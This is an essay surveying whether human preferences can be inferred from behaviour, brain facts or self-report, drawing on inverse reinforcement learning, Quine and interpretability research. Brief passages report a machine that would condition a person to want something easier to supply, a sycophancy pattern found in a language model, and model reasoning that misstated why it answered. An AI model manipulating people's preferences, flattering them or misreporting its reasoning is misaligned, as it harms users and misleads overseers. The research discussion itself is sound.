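A short post, *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*, gives a simple example of a bad assumption. Some methods assume that a person knows his own reward function and only has to communicate it. Suppose a machine asks a man what he really wants, and he says money and confirms that he is sure. Under that assumption, the machine starts maximizing his money. A machine that assumed people have clear preferences only about familiar situations would keep asking questions. For example, it might ask whether he would still want the money if he couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised him.

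Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study such mistakes mathematically. They suppose that a person's true reward function leads to her behavior through one planner, $g$, while an observer interprets the behavior with another, $f$. The observer then settles on some reward function that would produce the same behavior under $f$. His planner is robust to the mistake, within a margin $\epsilon$, only if

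$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; d(R_1, R_2) \le \epsilon$$

for all reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$. Here $R_2$ is the true reward function, $R_1$ is the one he infers, and $d$ is the distance between them. They use a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Rescaling and potential shaping therefore don't count as errors. They also require that the margin hold when the observer's planner is correct, and that his planner be able to explain any behavior he might see.

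*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an observer who misjudges the noise in Nora's choices gets the scale of her rewards wrong but still gets their order right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that the assumption of perfect rationality is not robust to any kind of mistake, mainly because it does not determine the order of most policies even when it is correct.

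Skalse and Abate also prove that, for the usual noisy planners, the observer's error stays small exactly when the person acts as the planner he assumes would act with a reward function close to her true one. Suppose fruit is worth 1 to Nora and cake 0.6, and temptation adds to the cake's score. An observer who ignores temptation will treat the whole score as her reward. If temptation adds 0.3, he will value cake at 0.9 and still rank fruit first. If it adds 0.5, he will value cake at 1.1 and get the order wrong. Her behavior hardly differs, since she eats cake on about 47.5 percent of evenings in the first case and 52.5 percent in the second.

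### Small mistakes with large effects

A tiny mistake about how much Nora discounts the future can do more damage. Suppose she can walk home directly or through a park, and she takes the park on 73 percent of days. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the observer thinks it is 0.91. He values the direct walk at 0 and concludes that the park is better by 1. At least two reward functions then fit what he has seen:

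| Reward function | Entering the park | Leaving the park | Total at 0.91 | Total at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Extreme | −909 | 1,000 | 1 | −9 |

If he picks the extreme one, a robot that uses it with Nora's real discount factor will steer her away from the park. A smaller mistake about the discount factor would not have protected him, because even larger rewards could offset it. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem affects every planner whose output is unchanged by potential shaping. On their scale from 0 to 1, the observer's error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5, however close the two discount factors are.

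The same is true of mistakes about how the environment works. Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis with the same title as the longer paper, gives the example of a slippery floor. A step to the right lands directly to the right or on one of the two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. One reward function gives 1 for every landing. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right, and 3 and 1 for the diagonals. Both average 1, so nobody could tell them apart by watching someone walk on this floor. On a dry floor, every step to the right lands directly to the right, so the first function gives it 1 and the second gives it −1.

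Small errors in the record of someone's behavior can also reverse the conclusion. If Nora prefers cake by 0.02, she will choose it 50.5 percent of the time, and if she prefers fruit by 0.02, she will choose cake 49.5 percent. An observer who is off by one percentage point may therefore get her preference backward. The mistake would do her little harm, because she barely cares which she gets. But the distance that Skalse and Abate use ignores the overall size of rewards, so it treats this as the largest possible error.

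They call their results a serious challenge to using IRL to find out what people want, because no model of human behavior will be entirely free of error and even slight errors can remove any guarantee. They recommend that researchers examine inferred rewards carefully, combine behavior with other kinds of data, and design machines that allow for the possibility that the reward function is wrong.

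A defender of shared assumptions can reply that these are worst cases, in which a single bad pair of reward functions can remove the guarantee. Nobody would believe that Nora loses 909 by entering a park and gains 1,000 by leaving it. If we assume no single reward is larger than 5, the mistake about her discount factor changes the park's value by at most 0.05. Skalse and Abate mention experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced those errors.

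Skalse finds that knowledge about the true reward function alone is not enough to avoid the problems with discounting and the environment. Every true reward function has very different rivals that fit the same behavior, so the learning method must also be unable to choose them. But a rule that excludes them is itself a normative assumption about what someone could plausibly want. An assumption about the planner is therefore not enough by itself, which gives researchers a reason to add assumptions about rewards.

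Even a sensible assumption may fail to protect someone if it only makes a bad reward function unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can leave a person alone or change what she pursues. Suppose that leaving Nora alone earns 0.10 by her present wants. Conditioning her to pursue something very easy to supply would earn 0.095 by her present wants and 1 by the new ones. If the machine assigns a 1 percent chance to the new wants really being hers, the expected reward from conditioning her is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.095, or about 0.104, so it will condition her despite assigning a 99 percent chance that this is not what she wants.

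### Whose convention?

A convention of language binds everyone who uses it. If a translator uses the wrong word for rabbits, the speakers will look puzzled and correct her, and both sides gain by settling on a common usage. It is less clear who should settle the conventions for interpreting what Nora wants. Her friends may think she has a weakness for cake, while the bakery holds that customers know what they like. Each can apply its own convention consistently, but Nora gets the dinner, and she may not have agreed to either convention.

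List's fixed states raise the same question. A monk and a collector may have very different ideas of having nothing and having enough. List allows the states of deprivation and satisfaction to differ from person to person, but then someone has to decide which states these are for each person.

Armstrong and Mindermann's own evidence suggests that this disagreement is substantial. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their values, and people partly overlook their own biases. An account of what Nora wants would therefore also reflect the culture, personality and history of whoever produced it.

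Defenders have a good answer for decisions that affect several people. Adam and Eve both accept that Adam's preference is stronger, so their convention binds both people sharing the soup. A government that distributes scarce goods could look for a rule that those affected would accept. Defenders can also point out that people disagree much less than they might. Hardly anyone believes that people generally pursue what they like least, or that pain is good for them. These shared assumptions are enough to reject the strangest decompositions, but they help least in cases like Nora's, where sensible people disagree.

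### Good reasons and truth

Even if everyone agreed on the assumption and it worked well in practice, it could still be false. Rossi argues that the ease with which people compare their preferences shows only that they believe in such comparisons, and they could all be mistaken.

Rossi thinks that Harsanyi's principle doesn't help to explain what people do, so it can't be defended on that ground as more than a convenience. Adam reaches for the chowder because he strongly prefers it to tomato soup, and adding that his preference is stronger than Eve's doesn't explain his action any better. Rossi also doesn't think that the principle makes our theory simpler. Even if it did, simplicity might be a practical advantage rather than a sign of truth.

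Part of this objection doesn't apply to Nora. Rossi accepts that the relative strength of one person's preferences helps cause what that person does, and the dispute about Nora concerns how she ranks cake and fruit. That ranking could help cause her behavior even if comparisons with Eve do not. But with suitable planners, both accounts of Nora explain everything she does, so explaining her behavior well is no reason to prefer either.

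List can accept much of what Rossi says. List claims that comparisons of utility are possible and need not be arbitrary, even if there is no fact of the matter about them. He could add that someone still has to choose which can to open, and that choosing without comparing the children is no fairer.

This reply is harder to combine with the warnings about mistaken models. Skalse and Abate measure an observer's error by the distance from a person's true reward function. If there is no true reward function, this distance is undefined, and a defender needs another way to explain what makes an assumption bad. The post about the man who wants money suggests constructing a person's reward function from her many partial preferences. A bad assumption would then be one that fits those preferences poorly. But the preferences may conflict, as when Nora wants cake at eight o'clock and wishes the next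 morning that she had eaten fruit. Different ways of combining them may give different answers, and choosing one would mean making another normative assumption.

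## Whether brain facts or a person's own word can settle what they want

Suppose we knew everything Nora would do in any situation and still couldn't tell whether she loves cake or can't resist it. The four views disagree most about whether anything else could settle the question. A realist thinks the answer may lie in her brain, while a defender of the no-fact view doubts that a scan would support either account. A simpler method, which most of her friends would use, is to ask her.

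### Reading wants from the inside

Davidson's interpreter may use only a speaker's behavior, while Lewis's may use every physical fact about Karl, including the state of each nerve. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies this contrast to AI. Lewis's version is impractical for people because nobody has a complete record of anyone's brain. We nearly have such a record for an AI system, since engineers can inspect the strength of every connection and the activity of every unit.

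Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a program would turn this information into a running list of what the system believes and wants. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then 80 percent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move.

The methods he reviews are better at finding beliefs than goals. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell from the network's activity whether a given square held a black piece. They could check the probe's answers against the board. When they changed the activity so that it indicated a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. Researchers have no comparable way to check a probe for goals. To train one for wanting cake, they would need examples of people who definitely want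 it, and whether people like Nora want it is still in dispute.

Knowing what a system's activity is about doesn't settle what the system wants either. An AI system that represents some group of people as being denied loans may believe that this happens, or it may be trying to make it happen. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the language model Claude that appeared when the model was being sycophantic, but Chalmers points out that a system can flatter people without having flattery as a goal, or even a concept of it.

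Most theories of what makes an inner state represent something rely on both what information the state carries and how the system uses the state. Use seems the better guide to goals. Roughly, a system wants something if it acts in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true. But this ties wanting to action again, and Chalmers says that theories based on use often leave much indeterminate.

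Lewis accepted that the physical facts leave some indeterminacy about single words such as "gavagai". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later added the rule that the correct interpretation gives words the most natural meanings available. "Green" therefore means green, not "green until a certain date and blue afterward". The same rule would favor "Nora wants cake" over "Nora wants cake until 2040 and soap afterward". But it can't settle whether Nora loves cake or is unable to resist it, because both are natural conditions.

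### Looking for "part" in a speaker's brain

One could reply to Quine that, in practice, we can work out what "gavagai" means. Suppose some pattern of brain activity, G, appears whenever the speaker says "gavagai". With enough observations, a scientist can show that G occurs with rabbits and not with, say, approaching storms. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always appear together, so this method can't distinguish them. But the speaker's brain may also have a pattern for parts of animals and another for whether something is attached. If both are absent when he says "gavagai", he probably doesn't mean "undetached rabbit part".

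This is reasonable evidence, and Quine's linguist had nothing like it, but to use it, the scientist has to know which pattern stands for parts. She might find one that appears when the speaker handles a severed rabbit's foot and not when he watches a rabbit run by. A rival could say that this pattern stands for *detached* parts, and that G alone covers the attached ones. The scientist's account is simpler, but Quine never denied that "rabbit" was the simpler translation. The test also fails to rule out proxy functions, because they can shift all her labels at once.

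Armstrong gives an example in which looking inside seems not to help at all. An agent named H can press two buttons, B0 and B1. It starts by pressing B0. An outside observer can press a third button, X, and each time he does, H switches to the other of its two buttons. After many turns H shuts down. That is H's complete algorithm, and Armstrong finds three natural accounts of what H wants:

| What H wants | What pressing X does | A similar event in a person's life |
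|---|---|---|
| To press B0 | Overrides H, until a second press restores it | Forced brain surgery |
| To press B1 | Frees H, until a second press confines it again | Release from annoying social obligations |
| To press whichever button it is now pressing | Changes what H wants | A change in what gives her pleasure |

One reader asked why Armstrong singled out these three, since H might equally want to press any buttons as often as possible, or want nothing.

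The hopeful view of gavagai is consistent with H if we take H only as an example. The speaker's brain has many patterns that a scientist can compare. But H only has to track which button to press and how many turns have passed, so it contains nothing that could represent a reward.

But Armstrong concludes more broadly that once we have observed someone thoroughly, including the wiring of her brain, we know her policy and can learn nothing more by observing her. This assumes that we can learn only what she would do from the wiring, but the gavagai test depends on our learning more from it.

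Two machines could both behave exactly like H but be wired differently. The first stores a score for each button and presses the one with the higher score, and pressing X swaps the scores. In the second, B0 always has the higher score, but pressing X disconnects the scores from the machine's arm and makes the arm press B1. We could find this difference by opening the machines, but not by watching them. It would then be natural to say that X changes what the first machine wants and overrides the second.

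We still have to assume that the scores represent what the machine wants, since someone could insist that they represent what it hates and that it always does what it hates most. But the assumption is modest, and it would help with Nora. If one process in her brain rated fruit higher every evening while another moved her hand to the cake, her friends would have good reason to say that she can't resist the cake.

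### Do people and machines divide the world alike?

A scientist who looks for "part" in a speaker's brain assumes that the speaker has that concept. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) ask whether we can assume the same of AI. They use the gavagai argument to show that a machine's fluent use of the word "apple" doesn't guarantee that the machine means what we mean by it. They argue that people and machines need to share concepts before they can share values.

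In one example, an image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. In another, a young child watches an adult pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and thinks the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult might find it hard to agree on how to share juice fairly, even if both want a fair share for everyone.

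These cases matter for inferred rewards because someone has to decide which states the rewards attach to. A kitchen robot whose category of fruit includes fruit-flavored candy can learn that Nora values fruit at 1 and still serve her candy when she wants fruit.

These cases are much easier than Quine's, however. A photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the mistake about snow, but no photograph shows a rabbit without its parts. Rane and colleagues also want shared concepts to let people communicate with machines as well as they do with each other. A robot could meet that standard even if Quine was right that reference is inscrutable, because people communicate successfully anyway.

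Inscrutability of reference makes little difference to satisfying what someone wants. Suppose that when Nora says "cake", the word refers to undetached cake parts rather than whole cakes. Anyone who serves her a slice of cake also serves her undetached cake parts, so a robot serving her would do the same thing under either translation.

### How many explanations fit one network?

If brain facts can settle what Nora wants, they should support only one explanation of what her brain is doing. Researchers can test this idea on artificial networks, because they can inspect every part of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute simple logical functions, then tried to list every explanation that met the field's usual standards.

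One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 *circuits* in it, or parts that do the network's whole job by themselves. They could interpret each circuit as about 536 different arrangements of logical steps on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

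Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number found by the circuit method rising from 38 to about 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. A brain is very large and does many things, so these two results leave it unclear how many explanations a brain would have.

An explanation of this sort needs a map that matches activity in the network to steps of the algorithm. A standard test of such a map is to run the network on one input, replace part of its inner activity with activity from another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly mild assumptions, for any algorithm and any network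 that perform the same task, there is a map that passes this test.

In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible maps did even better than the theorem requires. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With flexible maps, their algorithm perfectly matched even untrained language models with random connections. When they allowed only *linear* maps, which can rotate the pattern of activity but not bend it, the match was nearly perfect only for a fully trained model.

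An unrestricted map plays the same role here as an unrestricted planner does in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Even if we look inside Nora's head, we still need assumptions to limit the map, just as we needed them to limit the planner.

Restricting the method doesn't always leave a single answer either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the same sentence task in GPT-2, an early language model. They searched for one circuit and then for another that shared as few connections with it as possible. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, with only 96 in common, yet each got every answer right with the rest of the network switched off. When they collected 20 circuits this way, only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

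These circuits conflict only if we claim that each is *the* mechanism. Both can exist in the same model. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give evidence for this reading in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of words, using common words for some circuits and rare words for others. The circuits looked specialized, but the connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99 percent of a circuit's performance. When they tested their method on small networks trained to follow two different rules, it did find two different mechanisms.

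Results from *sparse autoencoders* are similarly mixed. These small networks break a larger network's activity into features, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them on the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the random starting point. Only 30 percent of the features were the same. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders pick up features that smaller ones miss, and that many of the larger ones' features are combinations of simpler ones.

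However, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that much of the disagreement between them came from dividing up the same activity in different ways. The features that seldom reappeared had little effect on the model's predictions, and as a group they covered much the same region of its activity in every run. This is close to Davidson's comparison with temperature scales.

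The best evidence that inner facts can decide between rival interpretations comes from Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list first and two that count, for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96 percent accurate, and compared the networks' inner activity. On a scale where 1 means that two groups can't be told apart, networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and sorting networks compared with counting networks averaged 0.01.

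So systems that behave almost alike can work differently, and we can detect the difference. But the method shows only whether two networks use the same algorithm, not which algorithm they use. To apply it to Nora, we would have to compare her brain with those of people who clearly love cake and people who clearly can't resist it. Sun and Toneva also say that whether two interpretations count as the same depends on how much detail we choose to ignore.

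Prediction in new cases may be a better reason to prefer one explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites evidence that researchers who locate the right variables inside a network can predict how it will behave on altered versions of a task. A map fitted to a random network gives them no such advantage. These experiments show how uncertain an explanation of logic or copying can be, but none of them concerned goals, and a desire for cake may be easier or harder to identify.

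### Does a speaker know what she means?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers John Searle, Simon Blackburn and Hans-Johann Glock object that Quine's argument would deprive speakers of *first-person authority*. A speaker knows what she means by "rabbit" without having to watch herself as a linguist would. If Quine is right, there is no fact about whether she means rabbits or rabbit parts, so she cannot know which she means, and the critics find this unacceptable.

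Quine accepted that indeterminacy applies even to a speaker's own language. He thought this was harmless, since it is still trivially true in English that "rabbit" refers to rabbits.

That seems too little to satisfy the critics. Someone who has never heard of quolls can also say that "quoll" refers to quolls, without knowing what the word means. But the critics have a difficulty too, because most people have never considered whether they mean lasting rabbits or rabbit stages, and it is hard to see how introspection could settle it. A speaker's authority over her meaning is more convincing when the alternatives make some difference to her, as "rabbit" and "hare" might.

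People seem to have more authority over what they want than over what their words mean. Nora can feel a craving without having a word for it, so her knowledge of it doesn't depend on conventions about language. But both accounts of her allow for the craving, and they disagree about whether it reflects what she prefers or gets in the way of it. Nora may be unsure about that herself, because even complete authority over how the cake makes her feel may not tell her whether she would be better off without it.

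### "I want to quit"

One morning Nora tells a friend, "I want to quit", meaning the cake. This looks like the evidence everyone was hoping for, but the friend still has to interpret it:

| What Nora may be doing | What the kitchen robot should do |
|---|---|
| Announcing a decision | Stop serving cake |
| Wishing that she didn't crave cake | Ask whether she wants help resisting it |
| Reassuring a worried friend | Carry on as before |

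All three are consistent with her eating cake again that night. The friend can ask what she meant, and with a shared language and some patience he will usually find out. But his conclusion still depends on assumptions about when people are honest and how well they know themselves. He needs the same assumptions to interpret her reply if she says, "I really mean it".

A theorist who relies on Nora's words to learn what she wants must therefore also decide what those words mean. If one manual translates her sentence as a decision and another as a pleasantry, they will support different accounts of her preferences. Lewis hoped to avoid this by working out Karl's wants first and using them to interpret his words. But then we can't use his words as independent evidence of his wants. We would have to work out both together, and more than one combination might fit.

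Reports may also change with the wording of a question, as they do with the order of questions. Nora might say no if a friend asks, "Do you want to give up cake?" and yes if he asks, "Do you want to eat fruit in the evenings?", even though both would mean eating fruit instead of cake. A realist can say that Nora has one preference and that one of the questions misled her, but her answers are also consistent with her having had no settled preference until a question prompted her to form one.

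Nora's words are still useful. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that reliably getting one agent to act on another's values requires language. When a homeowner hires an estate agent, or a person relies on a machine, trouble arises mainly because one of them knows something the other doesn't. Language is unusually good at closing such gaps because people can combine a limited stock of words into any number of new messages. Nora can tell a robot, "Fruit on weeknights, unless my sister visits", which it might otherwise need years of observing her dinners to work out. But LaCroix claims only that language is necessary, and it may still not be enough.

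We can sometimes check a machine's report against its inner process. Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Chalmers cites research in which this reasoning often misstated why the model gave its answer. Researchers can discover this because they have other evidence about what influenced the answer. Nora's friends seldom have such evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust her.

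### What findings would count

Suppose scientists find a brain signal that rates options before a person chooses. In people who clearly love a food, it rates that food highest. In people clearly struggling with a habit, it rates the alternative higher, and a separate pathway drives the habit. They scan Nora and find the second pattern. When they block that pathway for a month, she chooses fruit and doesn't miss the cake. The realist would then have strong evidence that she preferred fruit all along.

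A defender of the no-fact view could object that the scientists chose this signal because it matched cases on which people already agreed. That is true, but people also tested early thermometers on things they already knew to be hot or cold. Thermometers of different designs then largely agreed about everything else, which was a good reason to think they measured something real. So it would matter whether other signals, chosen with equal care, agreed about Nora. If half of them indicated that she loves cake and half that she can't resist it, and all predicted the effects of every intervention equally well, the no-fact view would look much more plausible.

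Other results would favor the remaining two views. If scientists could convert each account of Nora's brain into the others, and all of them led to the same dinner recommendation, the accounts would differ only as measurement scales do. If the verdict depended on how complicated a map the scientists allowed, as it did for Sutter and colleagues, it would rest on a shared assumption.

Nora's reports would count for more if she gave the same answer however her friends worded the question and was still content after getting what she asked for. Suppose she passes both tests and says she loves cake, but the scan indicates that she prefers fruit. The scientists would have to be careful about overruling her, because they probably identified the people who "clearly" love a food by asking them.
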